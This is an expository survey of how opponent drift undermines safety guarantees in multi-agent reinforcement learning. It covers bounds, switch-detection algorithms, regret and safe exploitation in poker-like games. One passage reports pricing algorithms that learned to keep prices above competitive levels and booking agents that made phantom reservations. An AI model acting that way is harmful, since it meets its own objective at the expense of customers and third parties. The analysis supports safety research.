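# Safety failures under opponent drift in multi-agent learning

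## What opponent drift is and why safety can depend on other agents

Multi-agent learning is machine learning in which several agents act in a shared environment and at least one of them learns from experience. Opponent drift is a change in how the other agents behave after one agent has finished training or passed its tests. Suppose a warehouse robot learns to cross an aisle at full speed because the forklifts there always stop for it, and it completes its tests without a collision. The warehouse then buys forklifts that stop slightly less reliably, and the robot begins to have accidents even though nobody has altered it.

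An agent's policy is the rule, usually a trained neural network, by which it chooses actions from what it observes. A co-player is any other agent whose actions affect the outcome, whether a rival, a partner or a bystander. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) uses "opponent" for every other agent, including partners, although the word fits best where interests conflict. "Opponent drift" is just as broad.

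### One game, many environments

Most of the theory of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect more reward, concerns a single agent. Its standard model, the Markov decision process, consists of states, actions, a reward for each action in each state, and fixed probabilities of moving from one state to the next. A Markov game extends this model to several agents, in which the next state and each agent's reward depend on the actions of all the agents.

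If the co-players' policies stay fixed, the game collapses back into a single-agent problem. Malenfant (2026), in *Reinforcing the World's Edge*, sets out the construction. Let $a$ be the agent's action, $b$ the co-players' joint action, and $\sigma(b \mid s)$ the probability that they choose $b$ in state $s$. Averaging the game's transition probabilities over the co-players' choices gives

$$P_\sigma(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_b P(s' \mid s, a, b)\,\sigma(b \mid s),$$

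and the same averaging gives the reward. The result is the agent's induced environment. Malenfant proves that, for any policy the agent might use, sequences of states and actions have the same probabilities in the induced environment as in the full game, and the expected reward is the same too. A co-player that acts at random is no obstacle. From the robot's side, a forklift that stops on 99% of occasions is a stretch of floor with a 1% hazard. This is why single-agent methods suffice, as Hernandez-Leal and colleagues note, so long as the others do not learn. There are conditions: the co-players' policies must stay fixed within a run and depend only on the current state, so if a co-player reacts to earlier moves, the state has to include those moves.

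Changing $\sigma$ in the formula changes the environment, even though the rules of the game stay the same. An agent's expected reward can therefore change even when its own policy is also fixed. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses this point to explain why the convergence guarantees of single-agent algorithms fail here.

Invented numbers for the warehouse show how large the effect can be. The robot makes 100 crossings in a shift. It earns 1 point for crossing at full speed and half a point if it first waits for the aisle to clear. A collision loses 100 points and ends the shift. With forklifts that always stop, full speed earns 100 and caution earns 50. With forklifts that fail to stop once in a hundred times, full speed has an expected score of about −0.6, and caution still earns 50. The best response, meaning the policy that does best against given, fixed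 co-players, has changed from full speed to caution. A longer test with the old forklifts would have given no information about the new environment.

### Safety against a set of co-players

Research on safe reinforcement learning usually treats safety separately from reward. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard approach, in which the designer defines a cost, such as 1 for each entry into a dangerous state, and limits its expected total. If the cost is 1 on failure and 0 otherwise, and the run ends at failure, the expected total is the probability of failure, apart from any discounting of later steps. Stricter versions require the limit to hold at every step. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adopts the strictest definition, under which a policy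 is safe only if every execution it can generate satisfies the specification.

With several agents, the cost depends on everyone's actions, so a safety claim is incomplete until it names the co-players. The definition that fits is this: a policy $\pi$ is safe against a set of co-players $\Sigma$ if

$$J_c(\pi, \sigma) \le d \quad \text{for every } \sigma \in \Sigma,$$

where $J_c$ is the expected cost, or the probability of a violation, and $d$ is the limit.

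To be safe against a set of co-players, a policy must stay below the limit against every member, not just on average. Suppose nine of ten co-players never collide with the robot and the tenth collides with it in 8% of runs. The average collision rate is 0.8%, below a limit of 1%, but the policy is still unsafe against the set. If the policy does pass against every member, the guarantee also covers a member drawn at random before each run, because an average of numbers below the limit is also below the limit. The guarantee may not hold for a co-player that switches from one member's behaviour to another's partway through a run. For example, one forklift might raise a barrier and then stand still, while another might leave the barrier down and drive up to it. Both are harmless, but a forklift that raises the barrier and then drives forward goes straight through.

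Drift therefore matters for safety when the new co-player lies outside $\Sigma$. The new co-player may also be harmless, but the old test does not establish that. Kushwaha and colleagues note that an agent among reckless others may be unable to guarantee its own safety without giving up a great deal of reward. They list safe learning in changing populations of agents as an open problem and say that safe reinforcement learning in non-stationary settings "has seen little study".

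### How far a small change can go

A co-player that has changed only a little can do only a little harm in a single step, but it can do much more over a long run.

The usual measure of the change is total variation distance: the largest difference in the probability that two distributions give to any set of actions. Suppose that in every state the new co-player's action probabilities lie within $e$ of the old one's. Now imagine two copies of a run side by side, one with the old co-player and one with the new, and with the same random draws for everything else. It is a standard fact about total variation that one can pair the two co-players' random choices so that, whenever the copies are in the same state, both pick the same action with probability at least $1-e$. As long as the choices agree, the copies stay identical. They agree at all $H$ steps with probability at least $(1-e)^H$. A violation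 that happens in the new copy alone needs at least one disagreement, and so

$$\Pr_{\text{new}}(\text{violation}) \le \Pr_{\text{old}}(\text{violation}) + 1 - (1-e)^H.$$

The warehouse example shows that the bound cannot be made tighter. The robot crosses at full speed, and harm occurs only if a forklift fails to stop, an action it never took in training, so the risk in training is exactly 0. If the new forklift fails to stop 1% of the time, the chance of at least one collision in 100 crossings is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, about 63%. If it fails 0.1% of the time, the chance is 9.5% over 100 crossings and 63% over 1,000.

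Malenfant uses a simpler linear bound, the number of transitions times the shift. The two bounds are nearly equal when that product is small. But for 100 steps at 1%, the linear bound is 100%, which is uninformative. Malenfant also shows that when several co-players act independently, their joint shift is at most the sum of their individual shifts. Ten forklifts that have each changed by 0.1% can therefore produce as large a shift as one that has changed by 1%.

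The bound can also be used to work out how large a change a safety case can tolerate. To keep the added risk over 100 steps under 1%, the shift has to stay below about 0.01% per step. Confirming this by observation is slow, because it takes roughly 30,000 observed steps to have a 95% chance of seeing an action with a probability of one in 10,000 at least once.

The strictest safety properties, those that must hold in every run, are also the most fragile. Malenfant gives an example with two routes to a goal, where a partner's policy initially always leads the agent along one of them. Every successful run then contains that route. Once the partner diverts the agent with any positive probability, this is no longer true. A limit on the violation rate can tolerate some change in the partner if the policy starts below it. If a policy's violation rate is one percentage point under its limit, runs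 last 100 steps, and each update of the co-player shifts its policy by at most 0.001%, the linear bound guarantees at least ten updates before the policy can cross the limit. Malenfant derives the same kind of guaranteed lifetime for patterns that recur in an agent's successful runs, and finds it inversely proportional to the co-player's learning rate. An exactly solvable two-player corridor game reproduces this relation with $R^2 > 0.9999$. The guaranteed lifetime is only a minimum, since a co-player that stops changing, or changes in an irrelevant way, may never break the pattern.

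All of this assumes the shift goes in the worst direction. A forklift's behavior can shift just as far in total variation without adding risk, for example if it sounds its horn 1% more often. How likely a shift is to be harmful depends on its cause.

### Five kinds of drift

The simplest case of opponent drift is replacement, where a different agent takes the co-player's place. This can happen even if no agent has learned anything. Kushwaha and colleagues give the example of an autonomous fleet that meets new types of vehicle.

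Co-players can also switch among fixed strategies, as robot soccer teams do when they change between prepared formations. Each strategy on its own induces an ordinary environment, so the agent's difficulty is noticing which one it is in. Separate research covers methods for detecting such switches, and *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is a recent example for teams.

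Other co-players learn for reasons unrelated to the agent they face. For example, a forklift whose maker retrains it each month to save fuel will brake differently as a result, whatever the robot does. This kind of drift often comes in small steps, and the lifetime calculation above applies when it does. The speed of drift is separate from its cause, however. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues classify opponents only by speed, into those that do not adapt, those that adapt slowly and those that change abruptly.

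A co-player may instead change in response to the agent's policy. If the robot always gives way, forklift drivers learn that they don't need to stop, and a test the robot passed in its first week no longer reflects conditions in the aisle. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (Chandak, Shankar and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes passive change, which has outside causes, from active change, which the agent's own past actions cause. In its example, which has no co-player, a robot can walk to its task each day for a reward of 8 or run for 10, but running wears out the motors and lowers both rewards from then on. A method that attributes the decline to outside causes will keep choosing to run, because running is better on any given day, and will make the damage worse. Anyone who judges one policy by how co-players behaved around another can make the same mistake.

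Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, call this kind of change endogenous non-stationarity. They also make the stronger claim that the harder a system exploits regularities in past behaviour, the faster the others adapt and make those regularities obsolete. This is a position paper, and it argues for the claim rather than measuring it. The claim is most convincing where exploitation harms the other side, since a co-player that benefits has no reason to adapt. Mutual adjustment can also do lasting damage. *The Price of Paranoia* (2026) studies the Stag Hunt, a game in which two players do best by cooperating but a player who cooperates alone does worst. Once drift, even temporary drift, pushes the probability of cooperation below a threshold, ordinary gradient learning, which adjusts each policy in small steps towards more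 reward, does not restore it.

Last, someone may optimise a co-player against this particular policy. A security tester who trains an attacking program against a finished defence is a clear example, and poachers who study the patrols of wildlife guards come close. The bound in the previous section gives no useful guarantee against such an adaptive adversary, because nothing keeps the shift small. An adversarial forklift can fail to stop at the first crossing, so the risk need not build up at 1% per crossing over 100 crossings.

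The kind of drift determines what a tester must estimate. If the co-player changes independently of the agent, whether by replacement, switching or its own learning, the tester still estimates $J_c(\pi, \sigma)$ and can in principle collect likely versions of $\sigma$ in advance. If the co-player responds to the agent, the quantity is $J_c(\pi, \sigma(\pi))$, and co-players collected around an earlier policy are not quite the right ones to test against. If the co-player is an adaptive adversary, the quantity is the maximum of $J_c(\pi, \sigma)$ over every $\sigma$ the adversary could find. In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, response and attack are the same, and the natural safety property is a safety floor, the policy's lowest expected payoff against any opponent.

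### Lost performance and lost safety

Many experiments on drift report reward or win rate but do not measure harm. A drop in reward or win rate shows that the policy no longer fits its co-players, but not whether anyone has been harmed.

Hernandez-Leal and colleagues give an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma that separates a loss of performance from a loss of safety. With the usual payoffs, two cooperating players get 3 points each per round and two defecting players get 1 each, while a lone defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. The opponent at first cooperates at random in a quarter of the rounds. The agent learns to defect, which is optimal, and averages 2 points. Then the opponent switches to tit-for-tat, which copies the agent's previous move. If the agent keeps defecting, it gets 5 at most once and 1 per round after that, when steady cooperation would earn it 3. Its performance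 has fallen sharply, but a player who always defects gets at least 1 in every round whatever the opponent does, and no strategy can guarantee more. If the safety property is that guarantee, the drift does not violate it.

The reverse can happen in the warehouse if a collision subtracts 10 points instead of 100. Among the less reliable forklifts, the robot that crosses at full speed then has an expected score of about 56 per shift, while the cautious robot still earns 50. The full-speed policy gets the higher reward even though it crashes in 63% of shifts. More generally, Kushwaha and colleagues point out that subtracting a weighted penalty from the reward does not guarantee that a policy respects the limit; the outcome depends on the weight.

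A low score is evidence of harm when harmless behaviour could not have produced it. Let $L$ be the lowest score that a run without harm can have, and let $D$ be the largest amount by which a harmful run can fall below $L$. If the average score is $J$, then at least a fraction $(L-J)/D$ of the runs involved harm. With the original penalty of 100, a shift without a collision earns at least 50 points and the worst shift earns −100, so an average of 35 means that at least one shift in ten ended in a crash. High scores are less informative, since an average of 80, far above what the cautious robot earns, could still include a crash in almost one shift in five.

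The inference also holds only if the score includes the harm, and scores often leave out damage to third parties. Trivedi and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which restaurant-booking systems make phantom reservations for their users and the restaurants' systems respond by overbooking. Some people end up without dinner while tables sit empty, even though every system has met its own objective. They also cite pricing algorithms that learned to keep prices above the competitive level without explicit communication, which raised the sellers' rewards while customers paid more.

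Even when harm lowers the reward, the drop may come too late to serve as a warning. One of Malenfant's experiments, a control task with outside disturbances in place of a co-player, compared two warning signals. One tracked the share of states from which the system would stay within bounds under the most extreme disturbances, and the other tracked the trend in reward. Over 64 test streams, the first signal predicted failures better, with an average precision (a score between 0 and 1 for ranking impending failures above false alarms) of 0.592 against 0.355. Interventions triggered by the first signal kept the reward at 0.994, while those triggered by falling reward ended at 0.458, no better than the 0.460 earned with no intervention.

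## Opponents that switch strategies: detecting the change and relearning

The simplest opponent that drifts during play alternates among a few fixed strategies. Researchers have built several algorithms that detect these switches and relearn, and they often test the algorithms on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs below are those given earlier, except that a lone defector gets 4 points instead of 5.

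The opponent has three strategies: tit-for-tat; Bully, which always defects; and Pavlov, which cooperates if both players made the same move in the previous round and defects otherwise. The best response is to always cooperate against tit-for-tat, always defect against Bully, and play Pavlov against Pavlov.

### Five responses to a changing opponent

Hernandez-Leal and colleagues sort learning algorithms into five groups by how they treat such changes.

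Some algorithms ignore an opponent's changes of strategy. Fictitious play, for example, counts the opponent's past moves, treats their frequencies as a fixed strategy and plays the best response to it. If the opponent defects for 100 rounds and then switches to steady cooperation, fictitious play takes another 100 rounds to raise its estimated probability of cooperation to one half.

Some algorithms adapt to a changed opponent by gradually replacing old observations with recent ones. WoLF-PHC ("win or learn fast"), for example, adjusts its policy in small steps and takes larger steps when it is losing. It suits opponents that also change slowly, and its convergence guarantee covers only play against copies of itself.

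A third approach is to prepare for a target class of opponents. Minimax-Q assumes the opponent tries to minimise the agent's reward. Hidden-mode models assume the opponent moves at random among a known set of strategies, and adding one new strategy to that set leaves the agent with a poor policy.

Algorithms that learn a model of the opponent start without a list of possible strategies. They assume that the opponent rarely changes strategy and keeps each one long enough for them to learn it. They don't account for an opponent that reasons about the agent. Theory-of-mind algorithms instead assume that the opponent is predicting the agent's behaviour, and they respond to that prediction. The designer has to specify the basic strategies from which this reasoning starts, and the method can require a lot of computation.

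### Three ways to detect a switch

Hernandez-Leal, Zhan and colleagues (2016), in *An exploration strategy for non-stationary opponents*, describe MDP-CL, which detects a switch by comparing two learned models. The agent plays at random for $w$ rounds and builds a Markov decision process from the record. In the prisoner's dilemma, the state can be each player's last move, and the transition probabilities are the observed frequencies. The agent then computes and starts to play the best response to this model. Meanwhile, it learns a second model from later rounds, and every $w$ rounds it measures the distance between the two. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the agent discards both models and returns to random play.

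MDP-CL can detect a switch only at one of these comparisons, and it misses some switches altogether. For example, if the agent has learned to defect against Bully and the opponent changes to tit-for-tat, the agent sees no difference, because tit-for-tat also responds to defection with defection. Drift exploration addresses this by having the agent occasionally try other moves even after its policy has settled. A single cooperative move would expose the change, but the agent would lose 1 point if the opponent were still Bully.

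*Detecting Switches Against Non-Stationary Opponents* (Hernandez-Leal, Zhan and colleagues, 2017) describes DriftER, which tracks the errors of one model instead of comparing two. The agent learns a model and a best response, then predicts the next state at every step and records whether the prediction was right. It uses these records to compute a 95% confidence interval for the error rate. If the upper end of the interval rises $n$ times in a row, the agent concludes that the opponent has switched strategies and starts learning again.

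DriftER's detection guarantee assumes that the opponent does not switch during the learning phase and that at each step it explores or makes a mistake with probability at most $\varepsilon$. If the upper bound then rises $n$ times in a row, with $n$ of the order of $\log\delta/\log\varepsilon$, DriftER detects the switch with probability $1-\delta$. The formula for $n$ comes from the probability of $n$ independent mistakes in a row, which is at most $\varepsilon^n$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.001$, three rises are enough.

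This limits the risk that the opponent's mistakes caused the run of rises, but not how long the agent waits for a run to appear. A wrong prediction generally raises the bound and a right one lowers it, so a stricter test against false alarms needs more wrong predictions in a row and takes longer to detect a switch. If the old model still predicts half of the new opponent's moves correctly, three wrong predictions in a row take 14 rounds to appear on average, and five take 62.

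Hernandez-Leal, Taylor and colleagues, in *Learning Against Non-Stationary Opponents in Double Auctions*, compared MDP-CL and DriftER in Power TAC, a simulated electricity market. Their version of DriftER needed rises in only some of the last $n$ steps to detect a switch. A rival buyer bid 20 for the first 100 simulated hours and 34 after that, when only the highest of the learner's five possible bids, 35, could still win. Over ten runs, MDP-CL took 85.0 hours on average to detect the switch and DriftER took 33.2. Each then needed a 25-hour learning phase, so the time from the switch to a new policy was about 110 hours for MDP-CL and 58 for DriftER, out of the 150 that remained.

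DriftER also traded about 50% more energy than MDP-CL but did not earn more. Average profit was 253 for DriftER and 261 for MDP-CL, a difference much smaller than the spread between runs. The experiment shows how long an agent can act on an outdated model, but because it measured profit and trade, it does not show whether anyone is harmed in the meantime.

BPR+ avoids relearning when the opponent returns to a strategy that the agent has already met. The agent keeps a library of known strategies, a best response to each, and a probability distribution for the reward that each response earns against each strategy. It also keeps a belief $\beta(\tau)$, the probability that the opponent is now using strategy $\tau$. After playing response $\pi_t$ and receiving reward $r_t$, it updates the belief by Bayes' rule:

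$$\beta_t(\tau) = \frac{P(r_t \mid \tau, \pi_t)\,\beta_{t-1}(\tau)}{\sum_{\tau'} P(r_t \mid \tau', \pi_t)\,\beta_{t-1}(\tau')}.$$

BPR+ keeps every belief above zero, because Bayes' rule cannot raise a belief that has reached zero. If the recent rewards are unlikely under every known strategy for several rounds, the agent learns a new model, computes a response and adds both to the library.

Hernandez-Leal, Taylor and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying and Tracking Switching, Non-Stationary Opponents*, tested BPR+ in the prisoner's dilemma. When BPR+ knew all three of the opponent's strategies, it detected a change from tit-for-tat to Bully within 3 rounds, while a version of MDP-CL with the same knowledge took more than 30. In another game, BPR+ did not know Bully at the start. The opponent began to play Bully at round 100, and BPR+ finished learning it at about round 160. When the opponent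 returned to Bully at round 300, BPR+ found the right response in about 3 rounds.

In the same experiments, drift exploration raised BPR+'s average from 0.99 to 1.67 points per round against an opponent that changed from Bully to tit-for-tat halfway through 100 rounds. A perfect player would have averaged 2. Against the other five pairs of strategies, exploration lowered the average by at most 0.05 points per round.

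As in the earlier example of constant defection, missing that switch lowers the agent's performance but doesn't compromise safety. The change from tit-for-tat to Bully is the dangerous one, because a cooperating agent then gets 0. It is also easy to detect, but only through the loss it causes.

### Harm before the agent has adapted

Suppose the opponent alternates between tit-for-tat and Bully every 100 rounds, and the agent adopts the right response 20 rounds after each switch. In a tit-for-tat phase, the agent gets 1 point in each of the 20 rounds before it stops defecting, nothing in the round when it first cooperates, and 3 points in each of the other 79, for a total of 257. In a Bully phase, it gets nothing for 20 rounds and 1 point in each of the other 80. It averages about 1.69 points per round, well above the 1 point it would get from constant defection.

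If the safety property is the 1 point per round that constant defection guarantees, the agent violates it in 20 rounds of every Bully phase, or 100 rounds in every 1,000. It averages only 0.8 points per round over a whole Bully phase. The shortfall doesn't show in the high overall average because the gains against tit-for-tat more than offset it.

The opponent can also lower the agent's average payoff by switching more often. If it switches every 31 rounds, the agent averages just below 1, and constant defection would do better. If it switches every 20 rounds, the agent always plays the response to the previous strategy and averages just under 0.6. An opponent that knows the delay can choose its switching interval to exploit it, which makes it an adaptive adversary even though each of its strategies is fixed and familiar.

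When a single failure is serious, a longer delay in responding to a change means a higher probability of harm. Suppose the forklifts in the warehouse alternate between 100 crossings in which they always stop and 100 in which they fail to stop 1% of the time. A robot that keeps crossing at full speed for 20 crossings after each change for the worse has an 18% chance of at least one failure in each such phase, and an 87% chance over ten phases. A delay as short as 20 crossings assumes some early sign, such as late braking. If failure to stop is the only visible difference, the first sign is a collision, which comes after 100 crossings on average.

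Exploring after a switch carries its own risks. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues point out that in a zero-sum game any departure from the best policy loses reward, and that an exploratory move can itself cause the opponent to change strategy. In the prisoner's dilemma, the loss can last. Tit-for-tat and Pavlov behave identically as long as both players cooperate, and they found that BPR+ sometimes mistook Pavlov for tit-for-tat with no loss of reward. Suppose an agent with this mistaken belief defects once to explore and then goes back to cooperating. Tit-for-tat would retaliate for one round. Pavlov defects after any round in which the two players' moves differed, so once it defects against a cooperating agent, it keeps defecting for as long as the agent keeps cooperating.

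The method of exploration also affects safety. DriftER learns with R-max, an algorithm that assigns the highest possible reward to any action it has not tried enough. This makes learning efficient because it encourages the agent to try the actions it knows least about, including any that are dangerous.

Relearning also takes time, and the opponent may switch again before the agent finishes. If an opponent has a 1% chance of switching in each round, it keeps the same strategy through a 25-round learning phase 78% of the time, and through a 60-round phase only 55% of the time.

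A switch in the middle of the learning phase can systematically distort the agent's model of the opponent, as well as adding noise. Suppose the agent plays at random while the opponent uses tit-for-tat for the first half of the phase and Bully for the second. Rounds that follow a cooperation by the agent and a defection by the opponent make up a quarter of the first half, when tit-for-tat always cooperates in them, and half of the second, when Bully always defects. The learned model therefore gives the opponent a one-in-three chance of cooperating in these rounds. It also implies that once both players have cooperated, cooperation will continue. The best response to this model is to keep cooperating, with the expectation of reaching mutual cooperation after a few rounds.

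This policy earns nothing in every round against Bully, the opponent's current strategy. DriftER may never raise an alarm, because if it predicts the most likely move under the model, it correctly predicts defection every time. A method that also compared actual rewards with the rewards predicted by the model would detect the problem. This is why DriftER's guarantee requires the opponent to keep the same strategy during learning.

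### Variation budgets, regret and their limits

Theorists measure the total drift of an opponent with a variation budget. If $\sigma_t$ is the opponent's policy in episode $t$, the budget over $T$ episodes is

$$V_T = \sum_{t=2}^{T} \max_s \mathrm{TV}\big(\sigma_t(\cdot\mid s),\, \sigma_{t-1}(\cdot\mid s)\big),$$

where TV is the total variation distance introduced earlier. The linear bound that Malenfant uses is this sum multiplied by the number of transitions in an episode. A complete change of strategy adds 1 to the budget. Nine such switches in 1,000 rounds use about as much as an opponent that wavers back and forth by 0.9% every round. The two are equal in total drift but pose different problems, since one consists of a few large changes and the other of many that are hard to see.

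The usual measure of a learner's success is regret, the difference between the reward it collected and the reward of some better benchmark. In the simplest version the benchmark is the best single policy in hindsight:

$$R_T = \max_{\pi} \sum_{t=1}^{T} J(\pi,\sigma_t) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} J(\pi_t,\sigma_t),$$

where $J$ is the expected reward in an episode and $\pi_t$ is the learner's policy. Dynamic regret is stricter and compares the learner with the best response to each $\sigma_t$ in turn.

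The variation budget $V_T$ limits how small a learner can make its dynamic regret. Suppose a learner restarts every $W$ episodes and loses about $\sqrt{W}$ in reward each time it learns from scratch. Over $T$ episodes, it loses about $T/\sqrt{W}$ to relearning. Drift between restarts adds at most about $W V_T$, since each unit of drift can reduce reward in up to $W$ episodes. The two losses are equal when $W$ is about $(T/V_T)^{2/3}$, which gives a total of about $V_T^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. Per episode this is $(V_T/T)^{1/3}$, which shrinks towards zero only if $V_T$ grows more slowly than $T$. If an opponent switches completely every 100 episodes, $V_T/T$ is about 0.01, and the per-episode bound stays at about a fifth of the reward range, ignoring constants, however long the game lasts.

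In a Markov game, an agent that cannot see its opponent's actions may be unable to keep even the simpler kind of regret low. For example, suppose an episode has 20 steps, with two actions at each step, one of them right. The state at each step is red or blue. Before each episode, the opponent tosses a coin for each step to decide which colour is live and which is dead. The right action in a live state leads to the next step's live colour. After a wrong action, the agent is in the dead colour at every remaining step. The agent starts in a live state and earns 1 point if it ends the episode in one.

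The colours look like coin tosses to the agent whatever it does, so it can learn only from the final reward. Only one of the $2^{20}$ (more than a million) action sequences earns the point, and finding it takes more than 500,000 episodes on average. The policy that plays this sequence would have earned the point in every episode, so the agent's regret grows by 1 per episode until it finds the sequence. If the agent could see after each episode which colours had been live, it would fail at most 20 times, because each failure would reveal one right action. Known lower bounds for Markov games with unobserved, changing opponents have the same exponential dependence on the number of steps.

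A more modest benchmark is the security level, the highest payoff a player can guarantee against any opponent. Some researchers call a learner "safe" if it always earns close to this amount, and the policies with a worst-case floor in the next section are based on the same goal. In the game above, the security level is 0 because an opponent could always send the agent to the dead colour.

Even where an agent can achieve low regret, this does not limit the harm in any single episode. Suppose rewards in each episode lie between 0 and 1 and a learner has a regret of 100 over 10,000 episodes. It falls short of the benchmark by an average of 0.01 per episode, which could mean a small loss in every episode or a total loss in 100 of them. There can be even more failures if the learner beats the benchmark in other episodes, because those gains offset the losses. Regret also excludes any harm that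 the reward does not measure. To limit harm in each episode, a method has to restrict the policies that the learner may try, including while it is learning.

Regret calculations can also leave out an opponent's reactions. Suppose an agent always defects against tit-for-tat, and its regret is calculated with the opponent's moves held fixed. The opponent defected in every round after the first, so cooperating in those rounds would have earned 0 instead of 1, and the agent appears to have no regret. But steady cooperation would have earned 3 per round, because tit-for-tat would have cooperated too. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues note that standard regret is inadequate for adversaries that adapt during play, and that researchers have proposed other definitions for them.

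### Opponents that adapt to the agent

Recognition from a library also fails when the opponent stops using fixed strategies. *Towards Efficient Detection and Optimal Response against Sophisticated Opponents* (2018) compared a BPR-style recogniser with Bayes-ToMoP, an algorithm that also allows for opponents that model the agent. When the opponent switched among fixed strategies every 200 episodes, both methods identified each strategy quickly. When it switched to an adaptive strategy that modelled the agent, the BPR recogniser failed, but Bayes-ToMoP still detected the change.

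More recent detectors try to react faster by watching actions instead of rewards. Mridul, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Opponent Policy Detection in Multi-Agent MDPs*, observe that MDP-CL, DriftER and BPR+ all need the opponent to keep the same policy for several episodes. Their method, OPS-DeMo, stores a bank of possible opponent policies and a trained response to each. When the opponent takes an action to which the assumed policy gives probability $p$, the error is $1-p$. The agent keeps a running total of these errors, which decays over time so that ordinary randomness does not build up. When the total passes a threshold, the agent looks for a better match in the bank.

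The decay calculation assumes that an opponent that has left the policy chooses its actions uniformly at random. A more selective change can go undetected. Suppose that under the assumed policy, the opponent drives on with probability 0.9 and gives way with probability 0.1. An opponent that follows this policy has an expected error of 0.18 per step, and one that chooses at random has an expected error of 0.5. An opponent that never gives way has an error of only 0.1, so it appears to follow the policy more closely than an opponent that actually follows it.

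Testing a strategy can also change the opponent. *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent* (2026) illustrates this with a game of taking stones, played against a program that keeps learning. The player wins only if the program errs in its reply, and the program becomes less likely to err in a position each time it meets it. Past wins therefore overstate the chance of winning the next game. As a made-up example, suppose the program errs 60% of the time at first and each game cuts this rate by 5%. After 20 practice games, the player will have won about 38% of them on average, but the chance of winning the next is about 22%. In the paper, a selection procedure may abstain instead of choosing a strategy, and it should rarely select one whose current value has fallen below a target.

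Malenfant's 2026 work on early warnings of failure also analyzes eight pairings of learned partners in Level-Based Foraging, a game in which agents collect food together. The results suggest that the patterns shared by an agent's successful runs also erode before the agent begins to fail with an old partner. Malenfant presents this analysis as exploratory, and eight pairings is a small sample.

### Steering the opponent towards stability

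An agent can also try to prevent drift. Wang, Shih and colleagues (2021), in *Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions*, train an agent to steer its co-player towards a single strategy. They give the example of two volleyball players who hesitate over a ball that falls between them. If one always steps back, the other learns to take the ball, and the task becomes easier for both.

Their method, SILI, assumes that the co-player keeps one strategy throughout each interaction and chooses the next one in response to what happened. A neural network compresses the record of one interaction into an estimate $z$ of the co-player's next strategy. It learns to do this by helping to predict the states and rewards that follow, so nobody has to label the strategies. The agent then maximises

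$$(1-\beta)\,R_{\text{task}} - \beta\, d(z_j, z_{j-1}),$$

where $d$ is the distance between the estimates for successive interactions and $\beta$ sets the weight on stability. Wang and colleagues report that this made learning the task more efficient in simulated environments that included driving and robot manipulation.

They also give two conditions under which this can work. The co-player must respond to the agent in a way that lets it settle on a strategy, and that strategy should be at least as good for the agent's task as any other. Without the second condition, the agent may do much worse even though its opponent is stable. For example, an agent that always defects against tit-for-tat makes its opponent defect in every round after the first, so both players then get 1 point per round instead of the 3 they would get by cooperating.

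The stability term also ignores the co-player's interests. For example, a robot can make forklift drivers very predictable by blocking an aisle until they all take another route. An agent that keeps its co-player to one strategy also gains little experience of the others, so it may be poorly prepared for a different co-player that does not respond to the same pressure.

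## Exploiting an opponent in poker and similar games while keeping a worst-case guarantee

A player can use only policies whose worst case it can accept, which limits how much it loses if its opponent changes before it notices. Researchers have developed this idea most in poker and other two-player zero-sum games.

### The value of a game and the safety floor

Let $u(x,y)$ be a player's expected payoff when it uses strategy $x$ (the usual word in game theory for a policy) and its opponent uses $y$. The safety floor of $x$ is then $W(x) = \min_y u(x,y)$. A minimax strategy is one with the highest possible floor. Von Neumann's minimax theorem states that

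$$\max_x \min_y u(x,y) = \min_y \max_x u(x,y) = v,$$

where $v$ is the value of the game. The player can guarantee itself $v$, and a perfect opponent can stop it from getting more. The exploitability of $x$ is the gap between the two, $v - W(x)$. In these games the minimax strategies are also the ones that make up a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best response to the other's.

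In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie, the value of the game is 0 and the minimax strategy is to choose each move at random with equal probability. This strategy averages 0 against every opponent, so drift doesn't change its average score, but it also can't exploit a weak opponent.

Suppose the opponent plays rock 60% of the time and paper and scissors 20% each. Always playing paper wins against rock and loses to scissors, so it earns an average of 0.4 per round. If the opponent then switches to playing only scissors, the same strategy loses 1 per round, and 40 rounds erase the average winnings from 100 rounds.

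A smaller flaw in the opponent does not make the best response less risky. Against an opponent that plays 34% rock, 33% paper and 33% scissors, the best response is still to play paper every time, which now earns an average of 0.01 per round and can still lose 1. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, found the same pattern in Leduc hold'em, a poker game with six cards and two betting rounds. Among the responses they plotted to several flawed opponents, the most exploitable was the best response to the opponent with the mildest flaw. A perfect adversary could win 3.01 chips per hand from it, where the ante is 1 chip.

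### A fixed allowance for each round

In 2004 Peter McCracken and Michael Bowling proposed a compromise in which the player looks for the $\varepsilon$-safe strategy that earns the most against its model of the opponent. A strategy is $\varepsilon$-safe if its floor is at least $v-\varepsilon$.

With an allowance of 0.1 in the example above, the best choice is to play rock, paper and scissors with probabilities $(1/3,\ 1/3+0.1,\ 1/3-0.1)$. This earns 0.08 per round against the 60/20/20 opponent and loses at most 0.1 to any other. Playing uniformly 90% of the time and paper the other 10% can also lose 0.1, but it earns only 0.04 against the same opponent. This mixture loses 0.1 to scissors and nothing to paper, so it doesn't use the allowance against paper. The better strategy moves probability from scissors to paper and can lose 0.1 to either move.

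Taking more risk eventually adds less to the player's earnings. The best $\varepsilon$-safe strategy earns $0.8\varepsilon$ per round until the allowance $\varepsilon$ reaches 1/3, when the player no longer uses scissors. At that point it earns 0.27 per round, two-thirds of the maximum. Earning the remaining third requires raising the allowance from 1/3 to 1.

Michael Johanson, Martin Zinkevich and Michael Bowling gave a way to compute such strategies in poker in 2007, the restricted Nash response. The player solves a modified game in which the opponent must follow the model $\hat y$ with probability $p$ and may do anything it likes otherwise. The player therefore maximises

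$$p\,u(x,\hat y) + (1-p)\,W(x).$$

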